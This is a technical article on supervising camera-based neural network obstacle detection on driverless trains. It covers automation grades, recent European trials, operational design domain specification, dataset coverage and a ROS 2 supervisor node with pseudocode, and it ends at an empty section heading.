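# Supervising camera-based AI on trains: keeping inputs inside the operational design domain

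## Cameras in driverless trains and the conditions they are built for

In automatic train operation, onboard equipment rather than a driver controls the train's traction and brakes. Railways rank it by four Grades of Automation (GoA), which Zeller (2025) describes in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote on a German research project about the safety of driverless regional trains. At GoA 1, a driver operates the train. At GoA 2, the driver starts the train and stays in the cab to watch the line, while the equipment accelerates, brakes and stops it. At GoA 3, there is no driver, but an attendant stays on board to handle the doors and emergencies. At GoA 4, the train carries no staff.

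GoA 2 is settled technology, even on main lines. According to *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026), European specifications have covered it since 2023 as a standard addition to ETCS, the European Train Control System, which holds a train to its permitted speed and stopping point. The next step up is much harder because it removes the person who looks out of the window. Metros use tunnels, fences and platform barriers to keep people and objects away from the trains, which lets lines such as Nuremberg's run without drivers. On regional railways, Gurnik and colleagues describe lines with no physical barrier, freight and passenger trains on the same rails, and frequent unprotected level crossings. ETCS was not designed to detect obstacles such as a cow or a stalled van, so something on the train has to detect them.

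### From camera frame to brake command

Zeller assumes that, with current technology, only machine learning can do this job in open surroundings. Such systems usually combine a forward-facing camera with a neural network, often alongside other sensors. The fullest public account of one in use comes from a 2025 Dutch trial, in which the national operator NS and the train builder CAF equipped a passenger train for GoA 4. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from camera image to braking.

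The camera is a stereo pair, with two colour cameras side by side. It covers a field 48 degrees wide and delivers ten images, or frames, a second at 1216 by 1024 pixels. A neural network, called the perception component, takes each frame and returns a list of detections, which are rectangles labelled person, train, buffer stop or road vehicle. The engineers trained it on 8,835 images and kept another 600 to check it.

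A rectangle in an image does not show how far away an object is, so the next stage calculates the distance. The object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two cameras, and the difference in pixels, the disparity *d*, gives the distance *Z* = *fB*/*d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B* is the spacing between the cameras. Disparity shrinks with distance, so a one-pixel error causes a larger distance error for objects farther away. In the trial, the distance error stayed below 10% out to 100 m. A second network estimates where the track runs, as far as the first switch, and the software then sorts objects by their distance from the rails. The train stops for anything on the track or within half a metre of it, and slows for anything up to a metre and a half away. The perception stage takes at most 100 milliseconds per frame.

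*Integrating Object Detection, LiDAR-Enhanced Depth Estimation, and Segmentation Models for Railway Environments* (Giannico, Nesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs three networks on each frame. One marks the pixels that belong to the track, one outlines objects and gives each a class and a confidence score, and one estimates the distance at every pixel. The system then corrects the distance estimates with readings from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance directly.

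Such a system must detect obstacles at least as far ahead as the train's stopping distance, which is *vt* + *v*²/2*a* for speed *v*, reaction delay *t* and braking rate *a*. Braakman and colleagues assume a delay of one second and a braking rate of 1.1 m/s². At 34 km/h the train then needs 50 m to stop, which is also the range at which the stereo camera consistently detected a person in static tests. At 80 km/h it needs 247 m. The camera's range is therefore long enough for yard speeds in good visibility, but far too short for main-line speeds.

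Engineers can at least measure range in advance. A subtler problem is that the network outputs an empty list both when the track is clear and when it fails to detect a person standing there. Confidence scores cannot distinguish the two cases, because the network assigns them only to objects it has detected. A train that brakes only for detections will keep going in both cases.

### Trials up to late 2026

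The Dutch train was one of several demonstrators in R2DATO, a rail automation project that ended in May 2026 and was part of the European Union's Europe's Rail programme. The programme's *TE06 Enabler 6* gives the project's target for perception as technology readiness level 5 to 6 out of 9, meaning a working prototype shown in realistic surroundings but still well short of a product.

Between June and September 2025, the train made 49 automatic runs between Hengelo and Enschede, covering about 392 km with a safety driver on board. Braakman and colleagues report that it missed no real obstacle. This is a good result, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. The team tested obstacle detection in at least ten runs at 20 km/h in dry daylight, using a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest. These tests provide little evidence of how well the system would detect a child in a dark coat in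 November, and the team states that the demonstrator is not a deployable system.

The Czech demonstrator, EDITA, has travelled farther. It is a 1976 railbus that the signalling company AŽD rebuilt, and it runs on a rural line of about 20 km between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (Kampík, 2026) lists two cameras of different focal lengths, two LiDARs and an infrared camera at each end among its sensors. From April to early October 2025 it travelled more than 3,000 km at GoA 3, and Railway Supply's *AŽD Praha expands its driverless rail project* reports that it responded correctly to animals and to a road vehicle that ignored a level-crossing signal. A driver still rides along because the law requires one (AFP, *Czech driverless train hits open track*, 2025). Trials combining modules from several suppliers followed in 2026. Kampík calls them successful, and AŽD,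 Alstom and Wabtec ran the train before railway experts in June (AŽD, *Czech Republic at the Centre of European Rail Innovation*). Neither account gives detection rates, so the shorter Dutch trial is more useful for judging a camera.

In Germany, the AutomatedTrain project finished in September 2026 with two vehicles. The first, a Siemens Mireo, starts itself up, tests itself and drives from the depot to its first station, reacting to obstacles on the way, according to Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*. The second is a converted Stuttgart suburban train. It isn't authorised to run driverless on the public network, so a qualified driver drives it there while the obstacle detection runs passively, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026). In New York, the city's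 transit agency plans to spend $5 million to $10 million testing a front camera that would alert the train's operator to people and objects on the track, Khalifeh reported in November 2026 in *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people*.

Orders and plans already go further than the trials. Denmark's state railway has ordered 226 GoA 4 trainsets for Copenhagen's suburban network, which DSB, Siemens Mobility and Stadler's *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen* (2026) calls an "open railway system". Jackson's *AŽD Praha's autonomous train is on track* reports that AŽD wants to begin commercial operation in 2029. But none of the trial trains yet carries passengers on an open line with only a camera and a neural network to watch the track. They have a driver aboard, run only within depots, or use the camera only to advise.

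### The operational design domain and the supervisor

Every result so far was obtained under specific conditions, such as summer, daylight, a yard or a speed of 20 km/h. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which an AI component is designed to work. For a train camera, it might include the line, the top speed, the hours of daylight, the kinds of weather and the state of the lens. People write it down before the train enters service, and railway standards increasingly shape how they do so. The ODD is a decision about where to use the network, and including snow in it does not make the network work in snow.

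Once the train is running, a supervisor has to compare current conditions with that decision. The supervisor is a separate function that determines whether the perception component's input, and so its output, can be relied on. In railway usage, "supervision" often means a person in a control centre, but here it means software on the train. The Dutch train already has a rudimentary check of this kind. If a cycle passes without a new image or a detection result, the perception unit reports a failure and the train brakes. This check detects a dead camera, but not a working one that delivers ten frames a second showing only fog. Zeller's project includes monitoring in operation as one of five pillars of its safety argument. This monitoring aims to prevent unreliable outputs when inputs differ from the training data.

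### Three sets of images

That aim sounds like the same thing as keeping inputs inside the ODD, and people in the field often speak as if it were. It is not, and much of the difficulty of supervision comes from running together three different sets of images:

- the images that fall inside the ODD;
- the images that resemble the model's training data (an image unlike that data is out-of-distribution, or OOD, whether or not it lies inside the ODD);
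- the images that the model handles correctly, which make up its model scope.

One of Zeller's slides treats being outside the operational design domain (ODD) and being out-of-distribution as the same thing. It classifies any element the ODD does not define, such as a shopping cart or a signal box, as out-of-distribution. This would be harmless if the training data matched the ODD exactly, but someone has to demonstrate that match, and Zeller's list of safety concerns includes insufficient data representation. The signal box is also a poor fit for this category, because it is an ordinary lineside fixture and no railway would want its presence to put a train outside the ODD.

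If NS put the trial train into service with an ODD of daylight, any weather except fog, and speeds up to 30 km/h, four camera frames would be enough to show that the sets differ.

| Frame | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on snow-covered track, by day, at 20 km/h | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Crowd near the track on a sunny afternoon, at 20 km/h; the model misses one person | Yes | Yes | No |
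| Stationary train 60 m ahead in sunshine, at 80 km/h | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worker in a reflective vest under station lamps at night, at 20 km/h | No | No | Probably |

The snowy frame is a gap between what the railway has permitted and what the model has learned from. The training images came from the trial's own test days, for which Braakman and colleagues record sun, cloud and some rain, but no snow. The model might cope or it might not. Gaps like this need not involve exotic weather, either. Giannico and colleagues found that their track-marking network produced broken outlines when an obstacle lay directly on the track, probably because the training data held few such scenes. An obstacle on the track is the very case the system exists for, so any sensible ODD includes it. (Their remedy is to reuse the last good outline, which works because the track changes little from one frame to the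 next.)

The crowd is the most difficult of the four because nothing about it is unusual. The Dutch team checked its model on 600 images from the same test campaign as the training images, and the model still missed distant objects, people in crowds and groups of parked vehicles. Such a frame contains nothing that should trigger a check for unfamiliar images, or a check on light, weather or speed.

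In the case of the stationary train, the speed of the train carrying the camera puts the frame outside the ODD. The same view at 20 km/h would be inside it. At the higher speed, the model's answer is correct but comes about 190 m too late to stop the train. The speed comes from the train's control system and is not in the image, so a supervisor that examined only images would let this frame through.

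Braakman and colleagues excluded night running from their trial, but they expect the models to work at short range under artificial light, and reflective clothing to be easier to detect. So the model would probably find the worker in the last frame. Rejecting that frame would cause a needless stop, but it would still be the right decision because nobody has yet shown that the model works at night.

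The railway cares about the last column of the table, the only one the supervisor cannot read. During development, people label the images and compare the model's answers with the truth, but in service there are no labels. The supervisor can check the ODD where a sensor or a map supplies the facts, and it can estimate how closely a frame resembles the training data. Let *O* be the set of images inside the ODD, *T* the set of those like the training data and *M* the model scope. A supervisor that tested for *O* and *T* perfectly would still accept every frame in (*O* ∩ *T*) \ *M*, including the sunny crowd. The supervisor must decide for each frame whether the train may rely on the network's output, and both tests give only indirect evidence for that decision.

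## Specifying the operational design domain for a train camera

A supervisor can test whether a frame lies inside the ODD only if the ODD is written as limits that a computer can evaluate. Railways start with the conditions a train can expect on its line, choose the subset in which the camera and its neural network should work, and then turn that subset into limits on quantities the train can measure.

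The operational domain is the set of conditions a train is expected to meet, and the ODD is the smaller set its camera system is designed for. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024), in *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*, take this distinction from ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard, where the "target operational domain" means the real conditions a vehicle may meet. Winter snow on a branch line in the hills, for example, is part of the operational domain even if the camera wasn't designed for it. On a closed metro, engineers can describe the operational domain completely. Wild, Becker and colleagues, in *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, consider it unfeasible to cover the whole domain of an open line, so a train there has to detect when it leaves its ODD and then reach a safe state.

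*Railway AI Systems*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, recommends keeping separate views of the conditions that are possible, those that are expected and those the system currently supports. The difference between expected and supported conditions determines how much time the train will spend stopped, slowed or waiting for a remote operator.

### DIN DKE SPEC 99004

The main railway document on specifying an ODD is DIN DKE SPEC 99004, *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), published by Germany's standards body, DIN. In Zeller's project, Fraunhofer researchers wrote a railway taxonomy and then led the group that developed it into this 57-page specification. The project's definition of an ODD closely follows SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of automation for cars. The definition covers the environment, restrictions of place and time,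 and any infrastructure that must be present or absent.

DIN sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, the same top-level categories ISO 34503 uses. For a train camera, a tunnel is scenery, fog is an environmental condition, and a person crossing the track is a dynamic element. The road standard also counts the vehicle as a dynamic element, so the scheme covers its speed.

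The DIN SPEC ties the ODD to a life cycle of eleven phases, numbered 0 to 10. Their names closely match those in EN 50126, the European standard for the reliability and safety of railway systems. Engineers begin with the operational concept, then define the system and its context, analyse the risks and set requirements. In phase 5, they choose the ODD's attributes and then reduce the ODD. Phase 7, which covers design and implementation, includes balancing the data and planning how to test, operate, monitor and deploy the system. Monitoring continues in phase 10, when the train is in service. Fraunhofer considers it essential to determine when a system has left the agreed operating conditions, which is the supervisor's job.

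The SPEC has less authority than a full standard. In its business plan, DIN (2024) let the consortium decide by simple majority and planned no draft for public comment. The members included Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. The plan excluded ODD descriptions for individual routes and ODD requirements for safety functions, such as detecting people in a hazardous area. The SPEC does include obstacle detection as one of its three sample use cases, with an excerpt from the taxonomy. But a railway could complete all eleven phases and still have to determine for itself how much fog is acceptable.

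### What belongs in the description

Fraunhofer's researchers separate the taxonomy, which lists only the things that can vary, from the ODD description, which gives their values for one system in one setting. If the taxonomy contains visibility in metres, the description might contain "at least 1,500 m". Their software, the ODD Workbench, stores both as machine-readable text that engineers edit much like program code. Some layers hold true-or-false conditions for what is suitable. Others hold ranges or sets of options, which can describe expected or measured conditions. The software can compare two descriptions and show the gaps, for instance between the conditions on a customer's line and those that a supplier's product supports.

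At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon adapted ISO 34503 directly, keeping some attributes, redesigning others, removing those that do not apply to railways and adding new ones. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes in Micro-Operational Design Domains*, use a Karlsruhe taxonomy with a fourth branch, operational conditions, which covers the task the train is performing. The task matters because the same object in the camera's view can require different responses. A locomotive about to couple to a wagon has to drive right up to it, but on any other trip it should brake for the same wagon on the same track.

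In *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, a paper from the French research institute Railenium, Louhichi and Sassi (2023) argue that a train can be unsafe even inside its ODD if its sensors cannot perceive the surroundings properly or a person misunderstands the system. Their "operational design condition" therefore adds the capabilities of the system and of the people involved to the ODD.

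Engineers build up the operational design domain (ODD) from the hazard analysis. They include a set of conditions in the ODD if its risk is acceptable. Conditions with unacceptable risk form a sub-ODD, and engineers look for further ways to control the hazard. The components must also suit the ODD, so if it includes rain, someone must check that the camera works in the same rain. The ODD stays fixed in service, while a "restricted ODD" changes to cover the conditions the system can handle at that moment. For example, if the heater on a camera window fails on a frosty morning, the ODD still includes frost but the restricted ODD does not.

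For a camera supervisor, the restricted ODD is the most useful of these ideas, since lenses get dirty and mounts work loose. The wider concept, the operational design condition, describes the right set of images but does not give the supervisor a way to test whether an image belongs to it. This is because Louhichi and Sassi count the ability to form a sufficiently accurate model of the surroundings as a system capability, and for a neural network this is very close to the model scope.

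### Whether the road-vehicle concept fits railways

Some railway researchers would rather not use ODDs at all. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) worked through the British drivers' union ASLEF to interview eight people who are drivers or work closely with drivers. The interviewees agreed that operating a train is fundamentally different from driving a car. Two explained that a car driver reacts to signals as they come, whereas a train driver has to know the signals, level crossings and station entry speeds kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks and sometimes months.

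The researchers object to the ODD itself for two reasons. First, it covers the conditions for which engineers "specifically designed" a system, but rolling stock combines older designs. Second, the combinations of conditions multiply quickly, because someone has to consider rain, darkness, and rain in darkness. They prefer an operational domain model, which lists the hazards that any system will meet in a given area. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), by the same group, adds that a line's infrastructure stays fixed while weather, lighting and stray obstacles vary, so engineers should analyse safety route by route.

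Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon accept much of this. They also reject a direct transfer of the road standard, because trains cannot steer around an obstacle, need long distances to stop, and normally have a section of track to themselves. But they keep the concept of an ODD and rewrite the taxonomy. An ODD can also be as local as the York researchers want. Wild and colleagues assume a train certified for one specific branch line, which is its ODD.

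The case for keeping the ODD is stronger. An operational domain model describes the conditions a train will meet on the line, which is the first step in any specification. It leaves out information the supervisor needs, such as whether a particular network works in fog. Listing rain and darkness separately also leaves the problem of combinations unsolved. Louhichi and Sassi give the example of a sensor that the sun blinds at certain angles when there is rain on the road. Separate checks on sun angle and rain could both pass that frame. The interviews are good evidence that trains differ from cars and that route knowledge matters, but the questions covered safety, automation and daily work and did not compare ways of specifying a domain.

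### Why "light fog" is not yet a check

An ODD might permit "light fog". Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 m, but "light" has no fixed value, and the fog's effect on a camera depends on how far the camera needs to see. Let *V* be the visibility, defined as the distance at which only 5% of an object's contrast remains. At distance *d*, the remaining share is about 0.05^(*d*/*V*). A train at 20 km/h needs about 20 m to stop, and with a visibility of 200 m, a person at that distance keeps about three quarters of their contrast. A train at 120 km/h needs about 540 m, and in the same fog a person that far away has almost no contrast left. To make "light fog" checkable, engineers have to choose a quantity such as *V*, relate it to train speed, find a signal that indicates it and use tests to set a cut-off.

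A detailed example of this translation comes from aviation security. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a ground-based camera system that detects drones. It first defines the system's ODD in everyday terms: drones between 0.5 and 1 m in size, in urban, suburban or rural areas, from 6 am to 10 pm, in sunny to slightly cloudy light. It then translates these conditions into properties of the image. Objects should cover 20 to 400 square pixels and appear evenly across the frame. The mean brightness should stay within a set range, and the main patterns in the image should have wavelengths longer than 20 pixels.

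A supervisor in service can use only some of these limits. It can calculate the brightness of any frame and the wavelengths in it, but it cannot measure the size of a drone or person that the network has failed to detect. The limits on object size and position are therefore useful only during development.

A train can measure some operating conditions, such as speed, position and time, with equipment other than the camera, and detect others, such as glare, blur and dirt, from the image. But some conditions can't be detected either way until it is too late, such as a fog bank around the next bend or a film of crushed leaves that will lengthen the braking distance. A railway can deal with some of these through an operating rule. For example, a dispatcher could suspend driverless running during heavy leaf fall. Belcaid and colleagues similarly suggested a ban on installing their system near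 airports, because distant aircraft can look like drones.

### A regional train at 120 km/h

As an example, a regional train has a top speed of 120 km/h on an unfenced line, and its forward camera delivers 10 frames a second. All its values are illustrative. At top speed, the train travels 3.3 m between frames, and it needs about 540 m to stop if it reacts within one second and brakes at 1.1 m/s², as Braakman and colleagues assumed for the Dutch train. This design is ambitious. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon consider onboard perception suitable only for trains running on sight, or for special situations such as entering a station, because braking distances are so long.

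The camera therefore needs a narrow view. Its frames are 4,096 pixels wide and 2,160 high and cover a field 20 degrees wide, which gives a focal length *f* of about 11,600 pixels. A person of height *H* at distance *Z* appears *fH*/*Z* pixels tall, so a 1.7 m adult at 540 m is about 37 pixels tall. This is just above the 36 pixels at which researchers, in one analysis in Zeller's project, assumed that a network should not miss a person. They assumed that it could miss a person shorter than 30 pixels.

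A 1.1 m tall child is only 24 pixels tall at 540 m and reaches 36 pixels at about 355 m. To stop within that distance, the train would have to stay below about 97 km/h. An ODD entry for "people on the track" therefore needs a minimum height, and that height limits the speed. The example allows 120 km/h on open stretches, on the assumption that unaccompanied children are rare there. That assumption would have to be defended in the safety case.

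| Condition | Illustrative limit | Signal that reveals it | What remains unobservable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Sunrise to sunset; mean brightness of 60–200 on a scale of 0–255 | Clock, date and position; frame brightness | A person in deep shade in a frame of normal average brightness |
| Visibility | At least 1,500 m | Visibility sensor on the train; contrast of mapped landmarks | A fog bank beyond the last visible landmark |
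| Precipitation | Rain up to 4 mm an hour; no falling snow | Rain sensor; streaks in the frame | A heavier shower farther down the line |
| Lens state | At most 2% of the frame blocked or blurred | Patches that stay the same while the train moves | A thin, even film that looks like haze |
| Camera angle | Within 0.05° of the calibrated direction | Position of the rails in the frame on straight track; motion sensor on the mount | A slow shift on a long curve |
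| Track type | Surveyed open line and stations; no depots | Train position and digital map | Changes since the survey, such as temporary works |
| Speed | Up to 120 km/h; up to 95 km/h near stations and level crossings | Train control system; digital map | Braking rate on slippery rails, until the train brakes |
| Tunnels | No tunnel within 540 m ahead, or within the last two seconds | Train position and digital map; sudden change in brightness | Anything in the dark beyond the entrance |

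At a visibility of 1,500 m, a person at the full stopping distance keeps about a third of their contrast. Whether this is enough depends on the network and can only be determined by testing.

The lens limit is too loose for the part of the frame that shows the track ahead. It allows dirt to cover two per cent of the frame, or about 177,000 pixels, while the distant adult covers roughly 400, so dirt that passes the check could hide that person completely. The ODD needs a second, stricter limit for this part of the frame. The camera angle limit of 0.05 degrees is strict, but an error of that size shifts an object 540 m away sideways by about half a metre, the same margin around the track within which the Dutch train stops for an object. This shift matters if the software takes the course of the track from a map. It matters less if a network finds the rails in the same image, because the rails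 and the person shift together.

The tunnel limit starts 540 m before the entrance because the train must be able to stop for an obstacle just inside the tunnel, and a camera set for daylight records the interior as black. Lens state and camera angle are conditions of the equipment, so they fit poorly under scenery, environment or dynamic elements. Railenium's wider concept covers such conditions.

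### Dividing the domain into micro-ODDs

Each row of the table covers one condition, but every frame combines all eight. If engineers split each condition into three bands, they get 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Some cannot occur and others hardly differ from one another, but testing even a fraction of them would take a lot of work.

Schäfer and Cichon instead start with a cell small enough to test thoroughly, which they call a micro-ODD. Engineers then add more cells, like tiles in a mosaic. The first micro-ODD is a simulated trip by a shunting locomotive from track 155 to track 112 in the Munich North yard, under a clear sky, between 10 am and 2 pm, and without coupling to anything. Schäfer and Cichon divided the route into four scenarios, each with a more complex track layout than the last as more tracks branch off.

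They also used plain cubes as obstacles, because a list of possible obstacles could never be complete. The smallest cube was half a metre along each edge, their minimum size for an object the train must recognise, and the largest was 3 m, about the size of a freight wagon. They ran each of eight variations of the scenarios once with each of six cube sizes and once without a cube, for a total of 56 test runs.

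Even in perfect weather, the runs exposed several faults. The software detected cubes smaller than 2 m, but with its default settings it failed to group the laser points from larger ones into an object, so it could miss an obstacle the size of a wagon. It also stopped for obstacles on the neighbouring track, because its map described the 1.5 km route with only 27 points and put the curves in the wrong place. When the track was empty, the locomotive drove past its destination because it had not been programmed to stop there. A test of a larger domain might have found the same faults, but their causes would have been harder to trace.

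The method can also be used for a camera, but the cubes are less suitable. The obstacle detection in these tests used LiDAR, which responds to shape. A neural network trained on people and vehicles might ignore a grey cube but detect a person, or detect the cube and miss the person, so the tests in each cell need realistic objects. For the regional train, a first cell could be a dry midday in summer with a clean lens, on straight open track, at 80 to 100 km/h. The railway could then add a cell for light rain and later one for a low sun, but it would have to test a low sun in rain as a separate cell.

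### Checking the data cell by cell

Engineers can use the same cells to check whether the training and test images match the ODD, by counting the images in each cell. An empty cell means that the ODD permits a condition missing from those images. The ODD Workbench automates part of this check by relating image labels to terms in the ODD and generating scripts that translate one into the other. A dataset's total size is a poor substitute for these counts. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Multisensor Dataset for AI-Based Environment Perception Published* (2025) announced more than seven million annotated recordings from real train journeys, but readers cannot tell from that number how many show a person on the track in the rain.

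*RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 12,205 frames with 33,556 marked people. It includes an impressive variety of people, among them children, elderly people, someone lying on the track and someone in a kangaroo costume. But the team took every fifteenth frame from video at 25 frames a second, so the set amounts to about two hours of footage. They filmed it on a single day in April 2024, at one test centre and with one type of camera, and recorded no night scenes. For the actors' safety, the train always moved away from them. Sorting the frames by type of person fills many cells, but sorting them by season or route leaves almost all empty, so the dataset's coverage depends heavily on which cells engineers count.

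Location matters. Wild and colleagues cite experiments in which object detection became much worse when training and test images differed in local features such as lane width. These differences mattered more than how realistic the images looked. The optics matter too. RailGoerl24's camera spreads a field of view of 85.7 degrees over 1,920 pixels, so an adult 540 m away would be only about three pixels tall. An adult about 48 m away would be as tall in those frames as an adult 540 m away is in the regional train's camera images, and could serve as a partial stand-in, though without the haze and with a different background.

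*Release of the Open-Data-Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer European collection that covers more conditions, with recordings from the German and French networks by day, at twilight and at night, in clear weather, rain and light snow. The labelling scheme includes tags for the weather and time of day in each frame, so the images in each cell can be counted. This count is needed because a dataset with images of rain and images of twilight may still have none of rain at twilight. The collection also relies on simulation for people and large obstacles on the track, since recording them in real traffic would be too dangerous, and the paper describes the release as prototype-scale. The regional train's most important cells, with a person on the track in poor weather, may therefore contain only synthetic images.

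As part of the same work, the French railway SNCF developed a score from 1 to 5 for how ready a dataset is for AI. One of its five criteria is how well the data reflect real operation. An earlier German dataset, OSDaR23, scored 5. When the York researchers used OSDaR23 with a standard detection network on pictures of British signals 400 m away, they got no valid detections. They attributed this to the dataset's resolution and its focus on obstacles and tracks. This was one informal check with foreign signals and another camera, so it does not discredit OSDaR23, but it shows why a general score cannot replace a count against a particular ODD.

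Engineers can fill an empty cell with new recordings or with altered images. Belcaid and colleagues found that 70% of the objects in their original images lay in a narrow area at the centre, although their ODD called for an even spread. They surrounded each image with background pictures and cropped the result at random, which spread the drones across the frame. Together with other alterations, this more than tripled the size of the dataset. Moving a drone within the frame corrects its position but doesn't add new drones or lighting conditions. Railway engineers would also want a different spread, because people on the track appear in the part of the image that shows the track.

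The other option is to remove the cell from the ODD. In Zeller's project, Fraunhofer's researchers found that a person detector was weak in inner-city scenes and suggested that the ODD might exclude such areas. A train could follow that rule because a map shows where the inner city begins. A rule that excluded only the crowds in which the network overlooks someone would be unworkable, because the train cannot tell when the network has overlooked someone.

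## How a supervisor node handles each camera frame

An ODD description only helps a moving train if software checks every camera frame against its limits. On the regional train, the software has a tenth of a second to check each frame. Engineers usually divide such work among nodes, small programs that each do one job and exchange messages. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a common framework for building nodes. It is middleware, a layer between the operating system and the applications, and it carries messages between the nodes.

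The EU project SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025, looked for ways to use neural networks in cars, trains and spacecraft that safety assessors could accept. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinated its six partners, and Ikerlan, a Spanish research centre, contributed the railway expertise. The project built its software on ROS 2. The middleware that SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released has separate blocks for supervision, diagnostics and monitoring, the decision function and safety control. In insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), BSC describes the blocks as replaceable, so a supplier could install a new perception component without changing the code that commands the brakes.

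### The path of one frame

Applied to the regional train, with an extra node for the ODD, this division gives seven nodes.

| Node | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | Raw image | Frame, frame number, capture time |
| Diagnostics | Frame; camera temperature, voltage and error flags | Health report for that frame number |
| ODD check | Frame; speed, position, map, weather readings | Pass or fail for each input limit |
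| Perception component | Frame | Detections, with frame number and capture time |
| Supervisor | Detections, health report, ODD report | Verdict, reason, expiry time |
| Decision function | Detections, verdict, speed, other sensors | Request to proceed, slow or stop |
| Safety control | Request; permitted speed | Command to traction and brakes |

The camera driver labels each frame with a number and the time of capture. The number lets the supervisor match reports about the same frame. Without it, the supervisor could attach a pass for the last frame inside a tunnel to the detections from the next frame, which sunlight has washed out. The time has to be that of capture, not arrival. Otherwise, a frame that waited two seconds in a queue would seem new, although the train has moved 67 m since capture.

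Diagnostics covers faults in the camera hardware, which can overheat, lose power or freeze. Engineers keep this job separate from judging the neural network because they already know how electronics fail and have established methods for handling those failures. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a tutorial that uses Zeller's project as an example, leaves hardware faults entirely to those methods.

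The ODD node compares the frame and the train's other data with the input limits while the perception component produces its detections. The supervisor then assesses whether those detections are trustworthy. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, describes three problems that SAFEXPLAIN's methods can reveal at this point. The input may differ from the training data, as when a dog appears before a network trained only on people. The model may give unreliable predictions even on familiar input. The image may also contain too little information, for instance because objects overlap. These checks concern the training data and the model scope but don't test the ODD, so the regional train needs a node that does.

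The decision function combines the verdict with the detections and requests an action. Safety control, which contains no machine learning, turns the request into a command and starts the fallback if requests stop arriving.

SAFEXPLAIN's car demonstrator uses much the same structure, though it runs only in CARLA, a driving simulator. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), a perception node finds lanes and objects, a supervision node monitors the quality of that perception, and a decision node applies fixed rules for braking and collision warnings. The middleware adds state, lifecycle and health managers, which start the nodes consistently and detect faulty ones.

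### Stale and missing frames

A supervisor that runs only when a message arrives will not run when messages stop. It therefore needs its own timer, which in this example starts it every 20 ms:

```
MAX_AGE = 400 ms

every 20 ms, on the supervisor's own clock:
    verdict = REJECT                          # the default
    d = latest detections

    if d is missing:
        reason = "no output"
    else:
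        age    = now - d.capture_time
        health = health report for d.frame_number
        odd    = ODD report for d.frame_number

        if age < 0:                           reason = "clock fault"
        else if age > MAX_AGE:                reason = "stale frame"
        else if health or odd is missing:     reason = "check missing"
        else if health failed:                reason = "camera fault"
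        else if odd failed:                   reason = "outside ODD"
        else if d fails the output checks:    reason = "doubtful output"
        else:
            verdict = ACCEPT
            reason  = "all checks passed"

    send verdict and reason
    if verdict is ACCEPT:
        also send d.frame_number and
                  expiry = d.capture_time + MAX_AGE
```

The supervisor node starts with a verdict of rejection and changes it only if every check passes, so a check that crashes has the same effect as one that fails. A missing frame needs no separate rule, because the latest detections get older until they exceed the age limit.

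The 400 ms age limit is a compromise between reacting quickly and tolerating a dropped frame. If a frame takes 20 ms to reach the perception component and inference, the network's calculation, takes 100 ms, the maximum in the Dutch trial, the supervisor gives its verdict within 140 ms of capture. If one frame goes missing, the next verdict comes at most 340 ms after the last good frame was captured, which is within the limit. If two in a row go missing, the wait exceeds 400 ms and the supervisor rejects. The train has moved 13 m by then. If the one-second reaction delay behind the 540 m stopping distance starts at capture, 600 ms remain for the decision and for the brakes to build up force. A stricter limit would save a few metres but cause a false rejection for every dropped frame.

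The expiry time protects against a failure of the supervisor. If the supervisor crashes just after accepting a frame, the decision function stops treating that acceptance as valid once the expiry time has passed.

In ROS 2, a deadline specifies the longest expected gap between messages, and a lifespan specifies how long a message stays valid. But *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) points out that ROS 2 may report a missed deadline without routing it to a fallback. Developers write that link by hand for every robot. The paper proposes that the middleware do this instead, and that it also check each output before publishing it, reserve processor and network time for the model, and hand control to a verified baseline when a check fails.

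This would save suppliers from rebuilding the same code, but it has only been proposed, not implemented. On a train it would also move safety work into the middleware, which assessors would then have to examine as strictly as the rest of the safety software. Lee and colleagues exempt a perception network from their scheme if a verified controller bounds its estimate. That exemption suits a train camera poorly, because a controller can limit the train's speed but cannot detect a person the network missed.

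The pseudocode also checks each frame separately. The regional train loses 3.3 m of warning distance if the network misses a person in one frame, and 33 m if it misses them in ten frames in a row. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that persistent failures are the real danger, because a well-designed system should survive a single wrong prediction. They propose checking the present output, a window of recent outputs and the trend into the near future. The window of recent outputs would show when a person is detected in one frame, missed in the next and then detected again. When they published, they had results only for the checks on the present output, from weld inspection at a Renault factory.

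### Safety patterns and the railway case

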